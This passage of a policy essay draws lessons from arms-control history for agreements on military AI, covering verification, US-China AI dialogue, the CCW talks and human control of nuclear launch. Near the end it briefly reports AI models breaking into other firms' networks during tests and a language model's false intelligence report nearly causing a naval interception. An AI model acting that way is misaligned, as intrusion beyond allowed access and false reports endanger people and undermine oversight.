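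In one of Baker's examples of a possible rule, states agree that large models must undergo training that makes them less prone to unintended behaviour before they are used in autonomous weapons. Chip records might one day confirm that a developer had carried out this training. They could not confirm that the army had installed that model, or that the training would work in unforeseen conditions. Given the limits of current methods that Fujimoto and Benz describe, even full access to the model would not settle whether the training would work in those conditions.

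Nuclear treaties mostly avoided regulating behaviour. The agreements of 1972 limited launchers, whose silos satellites could photograph, so verification didn't require knowing when Soviet officers would fire the missiles inside. Many proposals for military AI would regulate behaviour, such as whether a weapon chooses its own targets. Distinguishability, which is central to the account of arms control in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), is little help when the permitted and forbidden versions of a weapon differ only in their software.

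Checking such rules would require other evidence, such as test results, observations of how ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, and investigations after an accident. Investigations come too late to prevent the first violation. Test results could come earlier, but they would be subject to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Results detailed enough to show that a drone holds its fire when its confidence in identifying a target is low would also show an enemy how to lower that confidence. The INF negotiators found a way to identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one, but nobody has yet shown how to do the same for a weapon's software.

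## What the wider record of arms control says about success

Arms control doesn't always need inspectors. Armies have mostly avoided using expanding bullets in war since 1899, under an agreement with no provision for checking compliance. Researchers have compared dozens of attempts at arms control to find what the successful ones have in common. The comparison also bears on the dispute over the ABM Treaty, because circumstances and preparation vary far more across two centuries of agreements than within a single one.

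### Why some limits held and others collapsed

Scharre and Lamberth compare cases ranging from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the nuclear and humanitarian treaties of recent decades. They call a limit successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if a few states broke it or it eventually lapsed. By that standard, they rate about two dozen of the 44 entries in their summary table as successful or mostly successful. Six failed, and most of the others had mixed results or didn't last.

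On this explanation, arms control succeeds when states want a limit and the limit is workable. Whether states want it depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have restricted chemical weapons much more because nothing else can do what nuclear weapons do. States do sometimes give up useful weapons, however. Gas is one example, since the mere threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight.

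The factors differ in how far advocates of a limit can influence them:

| Factor | Effect on a limit | External or internal |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | States seldom give up a weapon that has no substitute | Mostly external: advocates can change officials' opinion of a weapon but not how well it works |
| Perceived horribleness | States more readily give up weapons that seem cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising | Both: the injuries are a fact, but campaigners can publicise them |
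| Clarity of the line | "No gas" is easier to keep than a rule with many exceptions | Mostly internal: negotiators choose the line |
| Ability to comply | Armed forces abandon rules that they can't follow in battle | Both: technology sets the difficulty, and negotiators choose the rule |
| Ability to check | States need some way to see whether rivals are complying | Both: engineers can improve monitoring, within limits |
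| Number of states needed | Fewer states can agree more easily | Mostly external: it depends on who has the weapon |

The two factors that seem to matter most, a weapon's military value and the number of states needed for an agreement, are also the ones advocates can control least. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. They also attribute much of the success of Cold War arms control to there being only two great powers. Their table lists the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe as having collapsed in a world with more powers. The conventional forces treaty is a doubtful example, since they trace Russia's departure mainly to a dispute over American missile defences in Eastern Europe.

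Military value is hard to judge separately from the outcome, though. A weapon that armies gave up long ago will look less useful than one they have spent decades improving.

One of the longest-lasting limits on a weapon needed the consent of only one government. After Tokugawa Ieyasu unified Japan in 1603, his government moved the country's gunsmiths to a single city, put them on salary and ordered very few guns. Japan largely did without firearms for 250 years, until American warships with much heavier cannon arrived in 1853. In Europe, popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but rival rulers all wanted crossbowmen, and the weapon was widely used by 1200.

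The rules on submarines failed because navies couldn't follow them. Under maritime law, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, and even a merchant ship could ram it. It also had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Germany largely kept the rule at the start of both world wars, then abandoned it within months. Britain had proposed banning submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, which would have been a much clearer rule, but France and others refused. Governments instead reaffirmed the existing rule in 1930 and 1936.

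A rule requiring a person to approve each drone attack could fail in much the same way. If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, its operators have to choose between losing the drone and letting it attack by itself. Negotiators might avoid this by banning a type of drone outright, but armed forces would have to be willing to give it up.

### What counts of treaties leave out

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes. In April 2026 the centre gathered about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students for two days to look for lessons for AI. One team, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

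- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: states can raise concerns, but there is no binding way to settle them.
- No oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40 per cent of the total, had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START, which has since expired.

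Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that governments had already dealt with the weapons easiest to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covered almost the whole world, so nobody needed to negotiate another in the next decade. Coe and Vaynman's work also suggests that enemies can agree without much trust if they can monitor each other safely.

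The four levels don't measure success. The ABM Treaty had no independent inspectors, only satellites and a commission for raising concerns, so it would rank as consultation under a strict reading of the definitions. But the classification isn't always strict, since it lists the SALT agreements as an example of independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked compliance themselves by satellite.

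A second team, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including how much access inspectors have and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. There were many exceptions, which the team thinks the politics of each negotiation explains better than the danger of the weapon does. Setting some of these scores beside Scharre and Lamberth's ratings shows how loosely verification and success are connected:

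| Agreement | Verification score | Scharre and Lamberth's rating in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Successful |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Successful in the Cold War, then collapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Generally successful, with exceptions |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Successful |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Successful |

States had little reason to put weapons in Antarctica or nuclear missiles on the ocean floor, so those treaties could work with little checking. The United States and the Soviet Union demanded strong verification for missiles because they valued them highly. A low score may therefore mean either that states didn't need inspections or that they couldn't agree on them. The scores also depend on weights that Miars and colleagues chose, though users can change them in the online tool.

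A list of completed agreements also omits negotiations that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database contains five treaties and that experts had done preparatory work for four of them. If six prepared and nine unprepared attempts also failed, the success rate was 40 per cent with preparation and 10 per cent without it. If twelve prepared and three unprepared attempts failed, the rate was 25 per cent either way, and preparation made no difference. The database would look the same in both cases, so it could not show whether preparation helped.

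Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* offers a better starting point because it lists every agreement proposed since 1945, with signature dates for those that were signed. To test whether preparation helps, researchers would still have to find out what advocates had done before each proposal. Neither Uppsala team tried to measure this, so their counts can't settle whether it mattered. Individual cases provide more evidence.

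### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, advances in laser technology meant that armies might soon be able to blind enemy soldiers permanently. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. The Red Cross brought together doctors, lawyers and military specialists to work out what such weapons would do to people. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for negotiating limits on particular weapons, agreed to ban blinding laser weapons.

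Circumstances helped the ban on blinding lasers a great deal. No army depended on these weapons, so no large group of officers stood to lose something they already used. Armies could also keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which have much the same effect in battle. The ban was so narrow that armies gave up little, and Scharre and Lamberth think this is partly why it has held, even though many armed forces could build the banned weapons. They also find its reasoning odd, since soldiers may legally kill the same people they may not blind.

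Advocates still had to act during the few years when the weapon was close enough to worry governments but not yet in general use. They also had to find a limit that armed forces would accept. The case supports preparing early, but only for weapons that armed forces can easily do without.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls the ban on blinding lasers a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Armies already use drones with some autonomy, and remotely controlled drones are a poor substitute where jamming is heavy. The closest parallel to the laser ban may be a narrow ban on a weapon that few armies want yet, such as small drones that find and attack people based on their appearance. Governments could define such a weapon by its purpose, as they did with lasers, but would have more trouble proving what a drone's software was for.

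### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Advocates had already changed the American government's view of the value of biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that they added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. Nixon gave up the American programme in November 1969, before there was any treaty. Britain had by then proposed a separate convention on biological weapons, while conceding that effective verification wasn't technically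 possible.

Meselson's argument was easier to accept because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in battle. Since the United States was giving up these weapons anyway, it had less reason to insist on checking that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history during the 1970s and 1980s. An accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Governments then spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the convention, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose company secrets and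 its defensive research.

Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is fair if success means that few countries have built such weapons. But one exception was a superpower, so the convention failed to restrain one of the countries whose restraint mattered most.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention within weeks of each other in 1972, under the same leaders and the same balance of power. The Soviet Union broke both treaties, but satellites found the radar at Krasnoyarsk while it was still under construction, whereas the biological programme stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades. Good relations between the powers therefore can't explain the difference. The ability to check compliance explains much of it, and that depended both on the technology and on what negotiators had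 chosen to limit.

States can develop autonomous weapons, like biological ones, with civilian equipment. Tefera and colleagues fear that military AI will be governed as biological weapons have been, with signed treaties and voluntary reports but no verification. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is more hopeful, because it shows that advocates can persuade a great power that a weapon isn't worth having. Advocates would find this much harder with autonomous drones, which are already useful in battle, than with a machine authorised to launch nuclear missiles.

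### Cluster munitions

A cluster bomb releases many bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States and Britain dropped about 2,000 of these bombs, containing 380,000 bomblets. Even at the official failure rate of 5 per cent, 19,000 bomblets would have been left unexploded.

Members of the CCW, which had banned blinding lasers, couldn't agree to ban cluster munitions because the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2007 a coalition led by Norway began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. Tefera and colleagues identify four changes from the CCW: states had to commit to the goal before negotiating, they set a two-year deadline, they allowed voting, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. In December 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions,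 and others joined later.

The campaigners against cluster munitions modeled their effort on the ban on anti-personnel land mines, which many of the same groups had won eleven years earlier. They also knew how to present a compromise as a simple rule. The convention bans members from using cluster munitions under any circumstances, but its definition excludes several weapons that some members wanted to keep. Australia, for example, was able to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

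To qualify for this exception, each submunition must be able to detect and attack a single target and must disarm itself if it fails. The convention permits these weapons, which find targets automatically, because they leave fewer unexploded bomblets behind. A government that wants autonomous weapons could similarly argue that they would spare civilians, and campaigners would need to answer that argument.

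The convention also benefited from its timing. After the Cold War, European governments saw little chance of a large land war and could give up weapons they weren't using. Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2022 no member had used cluster munitions and 29 countries had destroyed their entire stockpiles. The United States never joined but changed its policy on the weapons.

This progress weakened when circumstances changed. Russia, which also stayed outside the convention, used cluster munitions in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine used them too, and in 2023 the United States began supplying it with more. In 2025 Lithuania left the convention because of the threat from Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that year that they would leave the land mine treaty.

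Tefera and colleagues recommend an Oslo-style process for autonomous weapons, which governments are also discussing under the CCW's consensus rule. An Oslo-style process could probably produce a treaty, since the countries most attached to the weapons couldn't block it. They could still refuse to join, and their absence would matter more than it did with cluster munitions. Destroying European stockpiles reduced the number of cluster munitions whatever Russia did, but the companies and armies that lead in military AI are concentrated in a few countries. A treaty without those countries would leave the most capable weapons unregulated and would have to rely on stigma to influence the countries that have them.

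Campaigners would also find it harder to stigmatize military AI. Those who opposed cluster munitions could show people a bomblet and the child it had injured, but the harm that people attribute to military AI is seldom so easy to connect with one weapon. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. Tefera and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered this strike, because Maven only advises the people who order attacks.

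### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change what states did?

The states that joined these bans might have behaved the same way without them. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines 13 statistical studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed its members' behavior. Six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

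Even a clear relationship wouldn't show that the treaty was responsible, because governments chose whether to join. Some members had never wanted nuclear weapons. Nobody can reliably distinguish them from the members that the treaty restrained, because governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide their interest.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to avoid this problem. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances, then matched similar cases in which one country was a member and the other wasn't. Suppose two countries each had an estimated 60 per cent chance of being members in 1975, but only one had joined. If they then behaved differently, the treaty is a more plausible cause than it would be in a comparison of, say, Norway with Pakistan.

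In the matched cases, a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. As CSIS notes, matching can account only for motives that researchers can measure. A secret wish for nuclear weapons could keep a country out of the treaty and also lead it to start a programme. But such hidden factors would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result.

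This is fairly good evidence against the claim that treaties merely record what states were going to do anyway. It offers less support for the view that advocates play an important role, because Fuhrmann and Lupu tested the treaty's effects and not its causes. The treaty also had inspectors, and powerful countries were willing to punish violators. An agreement to stop dangerous military AI from spreading might need similar support, and the two leading powers would have to want it.

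### Circumstances and preparation across the record

The sceptics are mostly right about when great powers limit weapons they value. The main examples after 1945 are the American and Soviet agreements on missiles and missile defences, which only two governments had to accept. Frequent negotiation before the Second World War achieved much less. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading military powers met to discuss limits on weapons. Some of the resulting rules held, but those on submarines and on bombing cities collapsed in war, and the naval limits lasted only 14 years.

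Land mines provide the best evidence on the other side, because advocates changed the result while the weapon and the balance of power stayed nearly the same. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who had to act by consensus, adopted rules that still allowed anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in 1997. Under the ban, states have removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines, though the United States, Russia and China didn't sign it.

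Advocates can therefore achieve a good deal without the great powers, but an agreement like the ABM Treaty requires their participation. Of the cases here, biological weapons are the main one in which experts helped change a great power's mind, by arguing that the weapons were of little use to it. Advocates of limits on military AI would do best to look for uses whose military value generals already doubt.

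They can also help a willing government to get an agreement approved. According to *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018), presidents with a dovish reputation find it harder to win support for arms reductions, but they can overcome this by securing the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Advocates can start explaining military AI to such legislators long before there is a treaty to vote on.

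## Whether the conditions for an agreement on military AI exist now

The ABM Treaty came from two roughly equal powers that recognised a common danger. A reluctant Congress and thirty months of formal talks also helped. At the end of 2026, only some of these conditions exist for military AI. Which ones exist depends largely on the use of AI, because each use would require agreement among a different group of countries.

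### Two AI powers and three nuclear ones

The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement on the most advanced models could begin with those two governments, as the ABM Treaty began with two. Many more countries build armed drones, including Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and Israel. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would concern all nine nuclear-armed states, especially the United States, Russia and China.

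The United States, Russia and China have let most of their nuclear arms control lapse. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, which is starting a project on AI and nuclear risk, attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's build-up as well as Russia. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads, about three times as many as in 2020, and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time.

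Equal limits settled the dispute over missile defences in 1972, but they work less well for three countries. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,500 warheads, American planners would worry about facing 3,000. China still has far fewer than the other two and has little reason to accept a cap that would keep it behind.

The wider nuclear order is also in difficulty. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

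Meanwhile, the United States is planning the kind of missile defence that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump announced in January 2025, would defend the whole country against missiles, including those of Russia and China, and would put interceptors in space. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan that May. The plan could make an agreement on AI harder to reach. If Chinese leaders come to doubt that enough of their missiles would survive a first strike and get past the defence, they may want a faster response than human officers can give.

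Perry World House nonetheless thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on nuclear weapons or on AI in general. Governments already worry about it, and they could limit it without settling how many warheads each may have.

### A leader that wants to stay ahead

The American government believes it is winning in AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He rejected global regulation of AI on 19 November, the day he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping,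 in Shenzhen (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

The United States had the better technology in 1972 too, but the Senate might have refused to fund it. Critics of military AI have had no such leverage. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. They resemble the scientists who opposed Safeguard, but those scientists were fighting a single programme that could be defeated in a vote. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that legislators and diplomats are both failing to keep pace with the technology.

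Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds that the American and Chinese governments both worry about AI's part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, Beijing warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Chinese officials also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, which gives them a domestic reason to want human control.

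But each government also fears losing. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Missile defence was easier to give up in 1972 because neither superpower expected it to decide the whole contest between them.

### Frequent summits and few negotiators

Rival leaders meet more often now than they did before the ABM Treaty. No American president met a Soviet leader between the Glassboro summit of June 1967 and the Moscow summit of May 1972. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

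The United States and China have much less contact on AI below the level of their leaders. They held dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but in September 2026 they instead discussed it during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The delegations that negotiated the ABM Treaty included diplomats, military officers and weapons experts. Trade officials may be able to settle a dispute over chips, but they are poorly placed to discuss how an early-warning system fails.

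Trump and Xi have also been friendly at their summits but agreed on little. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remains unresolved. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the three meetings.

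In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi seems to have meant good relations in general, though the phrase sounds like the language of the ABM talks, since he also spoke in the meeting about trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Acton advised against using "strategic stability" in this loose sense, which commits neither country to protecting the other's ability to retaliate.

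### What the two governments have agreed

Despite all this, Washington and Beijing have taken several small steps since 2024, and other governments have adopted declarations of their own.

| Step | What states undertook | Whether others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, November 2024 | To maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US-Chinese dialogue, September 2026 | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Yes, but only that the meetings take place |
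| US-Chinese incident channel, September 2026 | To set up a link for communicating about AI incidents | Partly: a government can see which messages arrive but not which incidents its rival conceals |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | By the American account, to keep humans involved in major military actions | No |
| Declarations on responsible military AI, from 2023 | To follow principles on matters such as testing, training and legal review | No |

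President Joe Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement in Lima. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on any limit to military AI, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they also promised human control over the actions that inform such a decision. Under the Lima wording, software could still assess an attack, estimate the damage and recommend a response, as long as a person chose whether to launch.

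In September 2026, Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI, with another round due in November, and on a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

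Lonergan argues that the dialogue, the channel and the agreement are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The dialogue and the channel don't restrain either country's AI, and the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. As confidence-building measures they are a reasonable start, because a country needs little trust in its rival to talk to it by telephone.

The Shenzhen understanding is less important because the two governments describe it differently. Bessent gave three versions in one interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover every drone, while the third would allow a president to order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. In China's account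 of the meeting, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", but the account includes no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

An understanding that each side can describe as it likes will be of little use in a crisis. The ABM negotiators spent months on differences in wording, and their disputes in the 1980s over the word "currently" show why such differences matter.

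The declarations have more signatories but less support from the leading powers. More than fifty countries have endorsed one that the United States launched in February 2023, but China and Russia haven't. Its first version included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Washington removed that commitment before other governments endorsed the declaration that November. China supported a separate call to action at a 2023 summit in The Hague but declined to endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul. At a third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. Support for general principles has therefore shrunk as armed forces have made more use of AI.

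Unofficial talks have been steadier. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, retired officers and researchers to discuss AI in national security and work on a shared glossary. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author each propose steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses. The participants in these talks can't commit a government to anything, but the talks do provide some of what the Pugwash meetings provided in the 1960s, since officials who start negotiating will at least know what the other side means by "human control". It is harder to tell whether the talks have influenced policy. The United States already had a policy of human control over nuclear weapons before the Lima statement, so that statement is weak evidence that the experts persuaded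 anybody.

### How Geneva lost the word "negotiate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members banned blinding lasers in 1995. Their review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 was to decide what would follow these discussions. Løvold (2026) describes the conference in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

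Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, but a clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

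The convention's members decide by consensus, so the majority had to keep offering weaker wording. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". A protocol to the convention is a treaty that states can join, while an instrument might be only a political declaration. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three they were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling whether it would be legally binding.

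The result commits states only to more talks, so there is nothing to verify. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold, American diplomats helped weaken the text over several days and in the September expert talks, but Russia refused the final compromise, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on conversations in the corridors, but the changes in the draft support his main point.

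Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with cluster munitions. The 98 states that support a treaty already outnumber the 94 that signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008, although supporting a treaty at a conference is easier than signing one.

### Making human control more than a phrase

Narrow measures have done better than broad ones over the past two years. Keeping nuclear launch under human control requires nuclear powers to give up something few of them want, and notification requires only a message. A limit on autonomous weapons or training computation would require the leading countries to give up something they are actively pursuing. However, governments might comply fully with the narrow measures and be hardly any safer.

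Kimball calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient. The nuclear powers haven't agreed on what it means or held sustained talks on how each would apply it. In a crisis, commanders might have little time to think of responses beyond those generated by software. They might also trust the software's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias). Perry World House similarly regards a machine that launches missiles by itself as the scenario that governments find easiest to disavow. It expects AI's military effects to come as armed forces build AI into their training and routines.

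An example with invented numbers shows how much can go wrong with a human in charge. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is roughly

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01,

or 1 per cent. An officer who knows that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks could easily believe the reverse.

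Now suppose that nobody may act without a second alarm from an equally reliable system whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Both systems would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so the probability that a double alarm is real rises to about 99 per cent. But if one AI model interprets the data from both systems, a single mistake could set off both alarms, and the probability might stay close to 1 per cent. A person makes the final decision in all three cases.

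A useful agreement would therefore have to cover the systems that inform the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. In the example, they might promise to keep one source of warning independent of any AI model the others use. Kimball proposes that the main nuclear powers formally commit to keeping effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and that they hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One firebreak might prevent software from raising the alert level of nuclear forces.

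Rivals couldn't verify any of these safeguards without seeing inside a nuclear command system, which no government would allow. That is less of a problem than it would be for a limit on missiles, where secret cheating gives a country an advantage. A country that secretly removes its own safeguards mostly endangers itself, unless it values a faster launch more than it fears a mistake. Kimball would reduce the temptation to remove safeguards for speed by having nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This asks much more of them than a promise about software, and Golden Dome makes Russia and China less likely to agree.

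Notification is also difficult because nobody has published a definition of an AI incident, and some of the most likely incidents would begin in private companies. When American companies' models broke into other firms' networks during tests in 2026, the US government could have warned a foreign country only after the companies told it. Past experience with emergency lines between the United States and China is also discouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel may do better if officials use it for minor incidents first, so that a call alone doesn't suggest a crisis.

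Perry World House thinks some common objections to going further are overstated. It argues that AI changes quickly but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to capabilities that will remain unsettled for years rather than months. It also argues that, because companies develop the technology, some of its standards and tests are already public, and these are easier to write into an agreement than secret military procedures. The first argument is sound for nuclear command, where armed forces change equipment cautiously. It is weaker for drones, which armies in Ukraine have modified within weeks, and for analysis software, which a supplier can update overnight.

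Small agreements can also reduce the demand for larger ones. The 1963 test ban ended most radioactive fallout, and public pressure faded with it. The superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Leaders could similarly present a promise about nuclear launch as proof that they had dealt with military AI. Advocates could guard against this by asking governments to set a date to review the promise and discuss the next step.

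### Whether a shock could open the way

Governments sometimes accept proposals after a crisis that they had ignored before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow the following June. Thomas Schelling and others had already suggested such a link, so officials had a proposal ready. But a crisis can also block an agreement. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, and the Senate never approved it.

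The destruction of the school in Minab, on the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, might have been the kind of shock that pushes states toward an agreement on military AI. By Iran's count, more than 110 of the dead were children. The building had been a school for more than ten years, and the investigation that Tefera and colleagues cite blamed outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven system.

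This evidence suggests a targeting failure rather than a stray missile, but it doesn't establish that AI chose the target. If nobody updated an old database entry, the error is human, and the software that displayed the entry may not have contributed to it. No AI was involved in 1999 when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Intelligence officers had marked the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

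Tefera and colleagues go further and suggest that officers deferred to the system because the operation moved so fast, which would make Minab a case of automation bias. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of what the officers saw, how long they had or whether anyone questioned the target. To determine AI's role, investigators would need to know whether Maven had recommended the school or merely stored its location, and whether a slower process would have included a check against recent photographs.

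Whatever caused the strike, it has not visibly changed American diplomacy. Nine months later, American diplomats in Geneva were still helping to weaken the text on autonomous weapons. The understanding Bessent described in Shenzhen wouldn't have prevented the strike, because people planned and ordered the operation. A more mundane rule would have helped, such as a requirement to confirm with recent evidence that a building still matches its database entry. Campaigners could press for that rule without first proving what role AI played.

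The near-interception of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, after a language model had produced a false intelligence report, was a different kind of shock. A few months later, Washington proposed the incident channel to Beijing. The near miss may have contributed, but Bessent explained the proposal as a general move from opacity to transparency between the two leading AI powers. If it did contribute, it helped that the channel was simple and required neither side to give up any capability.

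### What favours waiting and what favours acting

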